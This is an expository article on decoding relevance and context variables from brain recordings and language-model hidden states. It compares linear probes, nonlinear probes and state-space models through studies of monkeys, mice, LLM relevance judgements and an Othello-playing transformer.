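# Decoding relevance variables from neural networks and brains: linear probes, nonlinear probes and state-space models

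## Relevance variables and what it means to decode one

Decoding means predicting a quantity from the internal activity of a brain or an artificial neural network. Researchers decode a rat's position from neurons in its hippocampus, and the tense of a sentence from the vector that a language network computes for it. They also look for quantities that concern the task more than the outside world, such as which input currently matters or whether a given input matters at all.

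In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013), monkeys watched a cloud of moving red and green dots and reported, with an eye movement, either the prevailing colour or the prevailing direction of motion. The shape and colour of the fixation point indicated which judgement would be rewarded. Mostly green dots drifting left could therefore require an eye movement to the right on one trial and to the left on the next. For the monkey to respond correctly on both trials, something in its brain has to differ between them.

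A relevance variable is a quantity that expresses whether, or how much, something matters to the task at hand. In the dots experiment it has two values, colour and motion. A relevance variable that a researcher proposes is only a candidate until someone shows that the brain or network computes or uses it, since the system may contain nothing that corresponds to it. "Relevance variable" is a working term, standard only in the information bottleneck literature, where it has a narrower meaning. Neuroscientists usually say "context", and people who build search engines say "relevance".

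### Where the idea comes from

Shannon's information theory measures how much information a signal carries and leaves open which part of it is worth keeping. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, filled the gap with a second variable. A recording of speech, X, contains far more than the words. For someone who wants the words, the second variable Y is the transcript; for someone who wants to know who is talking, Y is the speaker's identity. The relevant information in X is whatever X carries about Y, and Y is the relevance variable. The method then looks for a compressed version of X, here T, by choosing the rule p(t|x) for assigning codes to inputs that makes the following as small as possible:

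I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

I(A;B) is the mutual information between A and B, the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero when the two are independent. I(X;T) measures how much information T retains about the original, which should be small. I(T;Y) measures how much T retains about the transcript or the speaker, and it has a minus sign because it should be large. The number β sets the weight of I(T;Y) relative to I(X;T). At β = 0 only compression matters, so every input gets the same code. As β grows without limit, T becomes arbitrarily detailed. I(T;Y) can never exceed I(X;Y), because T depends on Y only through X.

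The best rule turns out to have a definite form:

p(t|x) = p(t) / Z(x,β) · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Under this rule, two recordings that allow the same predictions about Y receive the same code, however different they sound. A feature of the input is relevant if and only if it affects the prediction of Y.

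Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025) still use the term this way in *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*. In their example of a cell sensing a nutrient, the relevance variable Y may be the nutrient's future concentration. The method does not discover what matters to the cell, so the analyst always has to supply Y and its joint distribution with X.

The dots experiment requires a wider notion than this. Suppose that colour and motion each point to the left or right target at random, independently of one another, and that the cue picks colour or motion with equal chance. Let Y be the rewarded target. Over all trials, colour carries about 0.19 bits of information about Y. On trials with the colour cue, it carries a full bit and motion carries none. The cue by itself carries no information about Y, because both targets remain equally likely whichever cue appears.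 But nobody could solve the task without the cue, because it determines which of the other inputs is informative. Context counts as a relevance variable in this sense.

In information retrieval, the field behind search engines, relevance is a relation between a query and a document, as rated by human judges. Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, gave language models a query with a passage and tested whether the judges' rating could be decoded from the models' internal activity. In one of their two collections, the rating is a grade from 0 to 3, where grade 1 means that the passage is related to the query but does not answer it. About 17% of the pairs have that grade. The researchers ran the analysis once counting these pairs as relevant and once counting them as irrelevant. Strictly speaking, "related to the query" and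 "answers the query" are two different candidates for the relevance variable, and a result for one need not hold for the other.

### Activity, labels and held-out data

An artificial network passes its input through a series of layers. A hidden state is the vector of activations at one layer and at one position in the text or one time step. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream, and researchers usually take hidden states from this stream. Bernardelle and colleagues took theirs at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, because by then the network has had access to the query, the passage and the instructions.

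The counterpart in a brain is population activity, the vector of firing rates or spike counts of many recorded neurons in one time window. *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology* (Ebitz and Hayden, 2021) describes this vector as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. If the activity varies with a task variable along some direction in that space, that direction is a coding axis for the variable.

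Both kinds of data can be arranged as a matrix H, with one row per example and one column per measured activation, and a list y, with the value of the candidate variable for each row. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, explain how to build H from spikes. One of their data sets contains 21 minutes of activity from 164 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex. They divided the recording into 50-millisecond bins and predicted the velocity of a cursor from the activity in the current bin and the 13 before it, so H has 164 × 14 = 2,296 columns and roughly 25,000 rows.

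A row can also hold averages over many trials instead of activity from a single moment. Mante and colleagues recorded most of their 1,402 units (single neurons and small unsorted groups) in separate sessions, and combined the units' average responses to the same type of trial. Such a matrix can show what information about the task the average activity carries, but not how the neurons vary together on a single trial.

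A probe, which neuroscientists call a decoder, is a model trained to predict y from H. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) gives a definition that covers both brains and networks. It requires the researcher to define y independently of the system, from the experimental record or human judgements, and to restrict the form of the mapping from H to y. The paper also points out that prediction in this direction ignores everything else in the activity. A probe can predict a variable almost perfectly even if the variable accounts for a tiny share of the activity. Measuring that share requires fitting the reverse mapping, from y to H.

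With thousands of columns, a probe can fit chance patterns in its training rows. Researchers therefore fit it on training data, choose its settings on validation data, and report its score on test data used in neither step. Glaser and colleagues describe several ways this goes wrong: training on test rows, using test rows to compute the averages for normalising the data, or trying many methods and keeping the one with the best test score. Information can also leak less obviously when training and test rows are similar. Neighbouring time bins share much of their activity, so Glaser and colleagues tested on unbroken stretches of the recording. Bernardelle and colleagues kept all passages for a query on the same side of the split, since a probe could otherwise exploit peculiarities of a query in its training data.

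A score on held-out data must still be compared with a baseline. The judges gave grade 0 to 68.3% of the pairs in the graded collection, so a probe that ignores H and always answers "not relevant" is right about 68% of the time. Cohen's κ, the chance-corrected measure of agreement that Bernardelle and colleagues report, is zero for this probe. A variable is therefore decodable only if a probe predicts it on held-out data better than would be likely under a suitable null distribution. The null distribution is the range of scores that the probe reaches when the true link between activity and the variable is removed.

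### Predictable, simple in form, used

The claim that a network encodes relevance can mean that some probe predicts relevance from H. It can also mean that relevance is present in a simple form, such as a weighted sum of activations, or that the network uses it, so that changing its trace in the activity would change the behaviour. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

Successful decoding alone is weak evidence about what a layer does. As Ivanova and colleagues explain, if each stage of processing depends only on the one before, later stages cannot add information about the input. A sufficiently powerful probe can therefore decode from an early stage anything that can be decoded from a later one. Neuroscientists speak of "decoding from the retina". The retina carries enough information to identify an object in view, but nobody concludes that it recognises objects. Similarly, the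 text of a query and a passage determines their relevance about as well as any layer of a language model does. The layers differ in how hard that information is to extract.

Many neuroscientists use only linear probes, which compute weighted sums of neural activity, because a single downstream neuron could compute something similar. *Decoding the Brain* lays out this reasoning and calls its conclusion the decoder's dictum, which holds that if information can be decoded from a pattern of activity, that is good evidence that the pattern represents it. The argument depends on the probe resembling the brain's own readout, and Ivanova and colleagues doubt that it always does. Neurons perform many nonlinear operations on their inputs, as do most steps between the layers of a language network, so the next stage may be able to extract more information than a weighted sum can. A linear probe can also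 miss a variable that is present. According to *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, variation in other features of a stimulus can weaken or even eliminate the average response to the feature of interest, and without that response a weighted sum cannot recover the feature.

None of this shows whether the system uses the variable. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested a variable that was irrelevant to the task. They trained a recurrent network to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the presence of the c from the network's activity, well above chance.

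The same result held for real sentences. Tense could not help networks trained only on past-tense sentences, yet probes recovered tense from them with 78 to 83% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was about the same for networks trained on mixed tenses. When the networks started from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, accuracy dropped to between 61 and 63%. Most of the information about tense seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors and remained in the networks.

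Researchers have since altered the activity to test more directly whether a network uses a variable that can be decoded from it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could recover nesting depth from the residual stream, but on the harder versions of the task, removing the directions the probe used did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points. Further interventions suggested that the depth directions help to steer this attention, so calling depth "unused" would be a slight overstatement.

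These networks had only two layers, but the gap also appears in a much larger model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model with about nine billion parameters, and found that the features most aligned with a truth probe overlapped by only about 12% with the features that drive the model's output.

### Three families of methods

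Choosing a method largely means choosing what to assume about how the activity encodes the variable. Researchers who use a linear probe assume that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to decode the variable, so each activation contributes in proportion to its size, regardless of the others. Glaser and colleagues note that when this assumption is right, the probe needs less data and tolerates more noise. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network or a kernel method, lets the effect of one activation depend on the others, but is more likely to overfit. In their basic form, both kinds of probe treat the rows of H as separate examples.

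A state-space model makes use of their order. The researcher assumes that an unobserved latent state z evolves over time and generates the activity h. In the simplest linear version,

z(t) = A z(t−1) + noise
h(t) = C z(t) + noise

The matrix A describes how the state evolves, and C describes how the activity of the recorded neurons depends on the state. The central assumption is that the present state suffices to describe future activity, without further information about the past (*Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks*, 2021). A researcher can fit such a model without labels and then check whether z tracks the candidate variable. Other versions define the state as a known quantity from the start. In the Kalman filter that Glaser and colleagues tested, the state consists of the position, velocity and acceleration of the movement.

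Confusingly, "state space model" is also the name of a network architecture, an alternative to the transformer. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, describe a recent member of the family. Its predecessor Mamba-2 has the recurrence

h(t) = α(t) h(t−1) + γ(t) B(t) x(t)

where x(t) is the current input and α(t), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state survives; Mamba-3 adds a term for the preceding input. The equation resembles the one for z, but it contains no noise and leaves nothing to infer. Here h is an ordinary hidden state that anyone running the network can read off exactly, and training adjusts the parameters to make the network good at its task, such as predicting text. One can fit a probe to h as to any other hidden state.

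The two meanings are easy to confuse in the case of POSSM, the system described in *Generalizable, real-time neural decoding with hybrid state-space models* (2025). POSSM uses a network with this architecture to predict behaviour from spikes, so despite its name it is a nonlinear probe with a memory.

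## Linear probes: how they are built and what they show

Neuroscientists fitted linear decoders to neural recordings long before machine-learning researchers adopted them. The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares its classifiers to thermometers because they take readings at many places in a network without affecting it.

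"Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes" (Alain and Bengio, 2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer to predict the image's class. In ResNet-50, a trained network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the error on validation images was 99% for a probe on the raw pixels and 31% for a probe near the output, with an almost unbroken decline in between. Later layers cannot add information about the image, so they must be converting it into a form that a weighted sum can extract. Training requires that form only at the last layer, and the gradual improvement before it is a by-product.

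Alain and Bengio also probed a small handwritten-digit classifier before training it. Its random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A probe's good score may therefore not depend on anything the network has learned.

### Fitting and choosing a probe

The researcher first chooses where to take the activity from, either a layer and token position in a language model or a brain area and time window in a recording. A layer can be too large for a probe to use all of its activations. The first layers of Inception v3, another image network, have a few million activations each, and the weights of one probe can take up several gigabytes, so Alain and Bengio fitted those probes to a fixed random subset of the activations.

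Then come the labels and the fit. Suppose that training example i has activity hᵢ and label yᵢ. If the label is a number, such as running speed, ridge regression finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

L(w,b) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

If the label is yes or no, coded as 1 and 0, logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability and minimises a different loss:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·hᵢ + b)))

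L(w,b) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels, and a confident mistake increases it greatly. Both losses are convex, so fitting cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

The last term in each loss penalises large weights. With more activations than examples, some set of weights will usually separate the training examples perfectly. Without a penalty, the logistic loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, so no set of weights minimises it. A very large λ pushes the weights towards zero until the probe ignores the activity and predicts the average label.

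Researchers use validation data to choose a λ between these extremes. In their study of relevance in language models, Bernardelle and colleagues tried 13 values of λ, from 0.0001 to 100, at every layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so there were 416 candidate probes for each division of the data. The best of 416 test scores would be partly due to luck, so the researchers chose both λ and the layer using validation data, then ran the chosen probe once on the test data.

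They also report an "oracle score", for which they picked the layer on the test data. It was at most 0.037 higher than the properly selected score in any comparison, and often no higher. Choosing the layer on the test data would therefore have changed little in this study, but that may not hold where there are fewer data or the scores vary more between layers.

### Human relevance judgements in six language models

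Bernardelle and colleagues used models with 4 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Aya and Gemma families. Their main collection, TREC DL20, has 54 web queries and 11,386 query–passage pairs graded from 0 to 3. The second collection, MIRACL, draws on Wikipedia in seven languages. For each language, the researchers sampled 250 queries, with one relevant and one irrelevant passage per query.

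The prompts follow UMBRELA, an open reproduction of Bing's relevance assessor. Each contains the query, the passage and instructions to consider what the searcher wants, how well the passage meets that need and how trustworthy it is. The model must then output a score without any reasoning, from 0 to 3 for TREC and 0 or 1 for MIRACL. The probe uses hidden states from the same run of the model that produced the score.

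For TREC, the researchers divided the queries into five groups. They tested on each group once and used the remaining 43 or 44 queries for training and validation. Splitting by query matters a great deal because each query has about 210 passages on average, and its text appears in the prompt for every one. If the query-passage pairs were split randomly, a probe could score well on a query with mostly relevant passages just by identifying the query and predicting "relevant" each time.

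Splitting by query also gives a more accurate idea of how much evidence there is. The data include more than eleven thousand pairs, but each test score is based on only 10 or 11 queries, so the scores vary. With grades 1 to 3 counted as relevant, the standard deviation of the scores across the five groups was between 0.065 and 0.105, depending on the model.

In all six models, relevance was hard to decode from the early layers and easiest from the middle-to-late ones. The best layer was also in the second half of the network for most individual queries, so the pattern was not due to just a few of them. Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that relevance becomes linearly accessible once the model has integrated the query, the passage and the instructions.

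The rise with depth means something slightly different here than in ResNet-50. Alain and Bengio's probes read a whole layer, or a summary of it. Bernardelle and colleagues probed the hidden state only at the last token of the prompt, which is the same token for every pair. Before the first layer, that hidden state contains nothing about the query or the passage. Attention has to bring that information in from other positions, so the amount at the last token can grow with depth. A low score in an early layer may mean that the information has not yet arrived, or that it has arrived in a form that a weighted sum cannot use. Probing the passage tokens would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

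### Probes compared with the models' own answers

The most striking result concerns the models' answers. The table gives agreement with the human judges as Cohen's κ, counting grades 1 to 3 as relevant. The last column shows the share of passages each model rated relevant in its answers; the judges rated 31.7% relevant.

| Model | Probe (κ) | Model's answer (κ) | Passages the answer counts as relevant |
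|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.354 | 0.381 | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.344 | 0.321 | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.364 | 0.306 | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.346 | 0.185 | 76.5% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.379 | 0.241 | 72.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.331 | 0.193 | 76.8% |

For five of the six models, the probe agreed with the judges more closely than the model's answer did. Bernardelle and colleagues call this a gap between representation and expression, meaning that a model may encode evidence of relevance that its answer doesn't convey.

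However, the comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on thousands of human labels, while the model's answer was based only on the prompt. Among other things, the labels show how often the judges consider a passage relevant, and the constant b lets the probe adjust to that frequency. A model that answers from the prompt has no such data for matching the judges' threshold for relevance.

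For Llama-3.1-8B, this disadvantage alone is large enough to account for the gap. Suppose that its answers ordered the passages perfectly, so that the 76.5% it counts as relevant included every passage that the judges count as relevant. The model and the judges would then agree on 31.7% of the pairs as relevant and on 23.5% as irrelevant, or 55.2% in total. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same frequencies would agree on 40.3%. Cohen's κ is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

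κ = (0.552 − 0.403) / (1 − 0.403) ≈ 0.25

So the answers could not have reached the probe's 0.346 however well the model had told the passages apart. The same arithmetic gives a ceiling of about 0.25 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.31 for Aya-Expanse-8B, again below their probes. (These ceilings are approximate, partly because a few per cent of the Llama and Aya answers did not follow the required format.)

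The results for the other models support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B labels about as many passages relevant as the judges do, and its answers do slightly better than its probe. When only grades 2 and 3 count as relevant, the answers of all three Qwen models beat their probes, for example by 0.375 to 0.324 for Qwen3.5-9B. The probes for Llama, Aya and Gemma still beat those models' answers under this stricter definition, though the answers still label far too many passages relevant.

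A fairer test would also use labelled data to adjust the model's answer. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) takes from Llama-3.1-8B a probability that a document is relevant, and labels the document relevant if the probability is at least 0.5. A researcher could instead choose that cut-off using validation labels. If the adjusted answer then matched the probe, the original gap would have come from a badly chosen cut-off. If the probe still did better, there would be a much stronger case that the model contains relevance information missing from its answer, although the probe might still be combining cues that the model itself never combines into a judgement. Bernardelle and colleagues do not report this comparison, but they suggest that a model's habits in using the rating scale may distort its answer, which is close to the explanation proposed here.

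The only baselines are the generated answers and the oracle layer. κ for the probes was well above zero on unseen queries, so chance is not a serious concern. But there is no baseline for simple cues such as word overlap. Relevant passages tend to share words with the query, and a standard score such as BM25, which counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, would show how well word overlap alone predicts relevance. There is also no untrained model for comparison and no control task to measure what the probe can learn on its own.

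The probes are still useful for evaluating search engines. For Llama, Aya and Gemma, ranking the competing search systems by the probes' labels came much closer to the ranking from the official human labels than ranking them by the models' answers did, at least on measures that consider the whole ranking. A probe may be worth fitting when human labels are available for a few dozen queries. Testing whether a model relies on the probe's direction when it answers requires interventions, such as patching studies of relevance.

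### Task context in the mouse visual cortex

In the relevance study, the label describes a relation between two texts in the model's input. Hajnal, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous multiplexed population representations of task context in the mouse primary visual cortex*, decoded which of two stimuli was relevant to a mouse's task, which the mouse had to remember. The mice saw a grating at one of two angles while hearing a high or a low tone. In one part of the session the grating determined whether licking would bring water, and in the other part the tone did. Each part began with thirty trials that presented only the relevant kind of stimulus. After that, individual trials contained no cue to which stimulus was relevant.

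The researchers recorded from the primary visual cortex of eight mice and kept 196 neurons in total. They fitted a separate logistic regression probe to each 50-millisecond window of activity, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. Each window was divided into five bins, so a probe for an animal with 31 neurons received 155 activations per trial. They used tenfold cross-validation to keep the test trials separate from the training trials.

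Context was decodable throughout the stimulus presentation, with a mean accuracy of 0.67 ± 0.04 across animals. Accuracy for the grating's angle, which one would expect to find in visual cortex, was only 0.70. Accuracy for context was also above baseline before the grating appeared and after it disappeared, as expected if the animal maintains the context between trials.

For the baseline, Hajnal and colleagues gave the trials random labels, repeated the whole analysis 40 times and set a threshold slightly above the average result. They equate this threshold with a one-sided confidence level of 84%, which is lenient for any single time window. The agreement between eight animals is more convincing than any single result above the threshold.

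A harder problem is that each session switched context only once. All trials of one context came before all trials of the other, so anything that changed during the session, such as tiredness, thirst or the position of the electrode, also differed between the contexts. Shuffling the labels trial by trial breaks their link to these slow trends as well as to context, so a decoder can beat the shuffled baseline by detecting drift alone. Testing for context in such data requires a null distribution that preserves the drift.

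Splitting by group is not possible here because each context has only one block of trials. Neighbouring trials resemble each other for reasons unrelated to context, so the blocks are the groups, as queries are in the relevance study. The safe procedure would be to train on some blocks and test on others, which requires at least two blocks per context.

Hajnal and colleagues instead discarded every neuron whose signal showed signs of drift, even if only for part of the session. They also matched running speeds between the contexts in the three animals where this was possible, repeated the analysis on trials without licking, and used video to equalise other movements. None of these controls noticeably changed the decoding accuracy. In six of the eight mice, context was also easier to decode when the animal was following the rules consistently, a pattern that steady drift would not obviously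 produce. The researchers still leave open what the signal means, since nothing links it directly to the rules of the task.

### Training on some conditions and testing on others

Held-out data usually come from the same conditions as the training data. A stricter test holds out entire conditions. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting score cross-condition generalisation performance.

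A small example shows how it can differ from ordinary decoding. Let there be two contexts, c = 1 and c = −1, each with rewarded trials (v = 1) and unrewarded ones (v = −1). Apart from a constant, the average activity in the four conditions always has the form

m(c,v) = c a + v r + c v d

The vector a is the part of the activity that depends on context alone, r is the part that depends on reward alone, and d is the part that depends on the combination of the two. If the three vectors are at right angles and the noise is equal in all directions, a probe trained on data from all four conditions will use the direction a and separate the contexts.

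Now fit a probe to rewarded trials only. There the contexts differ along a + d, so this becomes the probe's direction. On unrewarded trials they differ along a − d. How well the probe separates them depends on the product

(a + d)·(a − d) = |a|² − |d|²

If d is short, the probe works almost as well on the unrewarded trials. If d is as long as a, the product is zero and the probe is at chance, even though ordinary decoding of context still succeeds. High generalisation therefore means that context changes the activity in much the same way whatever the values of the other variables.

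Bernardi and colleagues applied the test to recordings of 1,378 neurons from the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex in two monkeys. On each trial the monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. A correct response to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials the correct response to every image reversed without warning, and the monkey had to infer the change from its mistakes. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions. To test context, the researchers trained a probe on three conditions from each context, tested it on the remaining two, and averaged the results over all such choices.

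Eight conditions can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, most of which correspond to nothing in the task. Ordinary probes could decode nearly all of these divisions, but few passed the stricter test of generalisation. Before an image appeared, the highest-scoring divisions were mainly those based on context and on the previous trial's reward and action. For context, ordinary accuracy was about 0.9 both in the anterior cingulate cortex before the image appeared and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex afterwards, but generalisation was about 0.8 in the first case and at chance in the second.

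As a check with a known answer, Bernardi and colleagues trained an artificial network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. In the network's last hidden layer, a probe could decode all 35 ways of dividing the digits into two groups of four almost perfectly, but only the two divisions the network had learned to report generalised better than expected by chance. Ordinary decoding would not have shown which variables the network was trained to report.

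To set the chance level for the stricter test, the researchers moved the eight clusters of activity to random positions and kept the shape of the noise, rather than simply shuffling labels. Context usually remains decodable after this move, so a score above the baseline shows that the conditions are arranged in an orderly way.

Before the image appeared, generalisation for context was lower on trials that the monkey went on to get wrong, by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.065 to 0.069 in the prefrontal areas. Ordinary decoding fell by 0.053 to 0.069, almost as much as generalisation did in the prefrontal areas. This drop was not statistically significant, but its uncertainty was much larger than for generalisation, so the data do not show that only generalisation falls on error trials.

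The test is also limited because trials from the same context come from the same stretch of time, as Walters (2020) noted in a commentary on the preprint. Holding out one image does not remove this link between context and time, since the other images come from that stretch too. Bernardi and colleagues' monkeys switched context many times in an experiment, so a slow drift would line up with context less closely than it could in the mice. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference behavior* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2023) has since extended this work to recordings from neurosurgical patients.

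Bernardelle and colleagues ran the same kind of test across languages. They trained a probe on MIRACL pairs in one language, such as English, and tested it on held-out queries in another, such as Swahili or Japanese. A probe that relied only on English vocabulary would fail this test. The probes recovered some of the relevance signal in other languages, though less than probes trained on the test language.

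Transfer was best in the middle-to-late layers, which the researchers take as further evidence for shared meaning. They argue that transfer based on shared surface features should peak early. However, little can be decoded from the early layers at the last token in any language, which weakens this argument. A probe could also be partly detecting the coming answer, which is a simpler explanation than shared meaning. Just before answering, the model may already be preparing a 0 or a 1, and those symbols are the same for every language.

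Researchers can also train a probe at one moment in a trial and test it at another. Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, showed monkeys a cue that determined which later image would be the target, and recorded 627 prefrontal neurons. A classifier trained on activity from 100 to 150 milliseconds after the cue worked only until about 200 milliseconds. After that, only classifiers trained on later activity could decode the cue. Hajnal and colleagues found a milder form of this change in the mice. Probes for context generalized fairly well across moments within the same period, with an accuracy of 0.64 before the grating and 0.65 during it, but accuracy was only 0.57 when they were trained in one period and tested in the other. If a researcher fits one probe to a whole trial, a variable whose code changes in this way can seem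 weak or absent.

### Why weights do not show where a variable is

Once researchers have found a variable, they often want to know which neurons or units carry it. Inferring this from the probe's weights can lead to serious errors, and Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) show why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

A linear probe can give a large weight to a unit that contains no information about relevance. If the activity of unit 1 is relevance plus noise, h₁ = s + n, and the activity of unit 2 is the same noise alone, h₂ = n, then the best weights are (1, −1), because h₁ − h₂ = s recovers relevance perfectly. Unit 2 gets as large a weight as unit 1 only because subtracting its activity cancels the noise in unit 1.

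A unit with no signal can even receive the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two classes differ in their average on channel 1 but not on channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best weighting gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, channel 2 alone has practically none, and the weighted sum reaches 0.92. A channel that does contain the signal can also receive a small weight. Haufe and colleagues point out that a surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

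For linear probes there is a remedy. Instead of asking how to combine the units to obtain the variable, one asks how the activity of each unit changes with the probe's output, ŷ = w·h. The answer is the activation pattern:

pattern = Cov(h, ŷ) / Var(ŷ) = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activity. In the example with two units, the output ŷ equals s. If relevance and noise are independent, the covariance of ŷ with h₁ is the variance of s, and its covariance with h₂ is zero. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which correctly assigns relevance to the first unit only. The weights and the pattern point in the same direction only if the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is seldom true of recorded neurons or hidden states.

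A linear probe thus yields two coding axes, one for reading a variable out and one along which the activity varies with it, and the two are easily confused. Hajnal and colleagues found that the same neurons had large weights in the probes for context and for the grating, and took this as confirmation that individual neurons carry both. The weights alone cannot establish that, but their plots of single neurons are better evidence, because they show average firing rates that differ between contexts. They also report that the weight vectors for context and grating are nearly at right angles. Correlated noise could also produce or hide such an angle, but they checked more directly and found that context could be decoded barely better than chance from activity along the grating axis alone. Bernardi and colleagues avoided the problem when they measured how parallel the coding axes for context are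 in different conditions, because they used differences between average firing rates instead of probe weights.

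## Nonlinear probes and how to compare them with linear ones

The usual nonlinear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that passes the activity through one or more hidden layers of its own. With one hidden layer it computes

ŷ = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of fitted weights, g sets negative values to zero, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Without g, the two matrices could be multiplied into one, and the probe would be linear.

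A kernel probe instead compares the activity h with the activity hᵢ of every training example:

score(h) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(hᵢ, h) + b

The function k measures similarity, and the researcher fits the numbers αᵢ. If k is the product hᵢ·h, the probe is linear. If k is (1 + hᵢ·h)², the probe is equivalent to a linear one that also receives the square of every activation and the product of every pair. A Gaussian kernel, which falls off with the distance between hᵢ and h, allows boundaries of almost any shape. Kernel probes keep the convex losses of ridge and logistic regression, but comparing all pairs of examples takes a lot of computation when the data set is large. MLPs are more practical with millions of examples, but their loss is not convex, so two training runs can produce different probes.

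### When the variable is a product

Suppose one unit holds a context c and another holds a stimulus feature m. Each is +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the label is the product y = cm. The correct response in Bernardi and colleagues' experiment had this structure, because it reversed for every image when the context changed.

A linear classifier answers +1 when w₁c + w₂m + b is positive. To get both positive cases right, it needs

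w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0

Adding these gives b > 0. The two negative cases require

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

which gives b < 0. No linear classifier can therefore get more than three of the four cases right. One that does so answers +1 only when c and m are both +1. Logistic regression does not even find that solution: its loss is lowest when both weights are zero, which leaves it at chance.

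A probe with a product term gets all four cases right. So does an MLP with two hidden units, g(c + m) and g(−c − m). Their sum is 2 when c and m agree and 0 when they differ, so subtracting 1 gives the label.

With a third unit whose activity is cm, a linear probe can make no mistakes by putting all its weight on that unit. Since c and m already determined the label, the new unit only puts existing information into a form that a weighted sum can use.

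### Black and white, mine and yours

A well-known disagreement about a network that plays Othello turned out to be a case of this kind. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games. The network received only lists of moves and learned to predict a legal next move, with an error rate of 0.01%.

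The legal moves depend on the discs on the board, so the researchers tried to decode from the hidden states whether each tile was black, white or empty. Their linear probes were wrong about 20 to 23% of the time. MLP probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained copy of the network. They concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

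Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Their figures for the original labels differ somewhat from those of Li, Hopkins and colleagues, but show the same pattern.

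| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the earliest hidden state | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Let r be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let s be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when rs = 1 and white when rs = −1, so colour is a product of two variables, like the label in the example above. An MLP can compute this product from r and s, but a linear probe can decode colour only if the activations already represent the product linearly.

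The 75% ceiling fits this explanation. Averaged over a game, roughly half the tiles are empty, and Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can distinguish empty tiles from occupied ones almost perfectly after the first attention step. A probe that classifies empty tiles correctly and picks the colour of the others at random will be right about three-quarters of the time.

The relative labels also suit the network's task because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. A linear probe for these labels worked even in a single-layer network.

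Nanda and colleagues also changed hidden states by adding the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction, and checked whether the model then predicted the moves that were legal on the altered board. When they flipped the colour of a disc, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. The more complicated edits that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had made with their MLP probes left an average of 0.12 errors.

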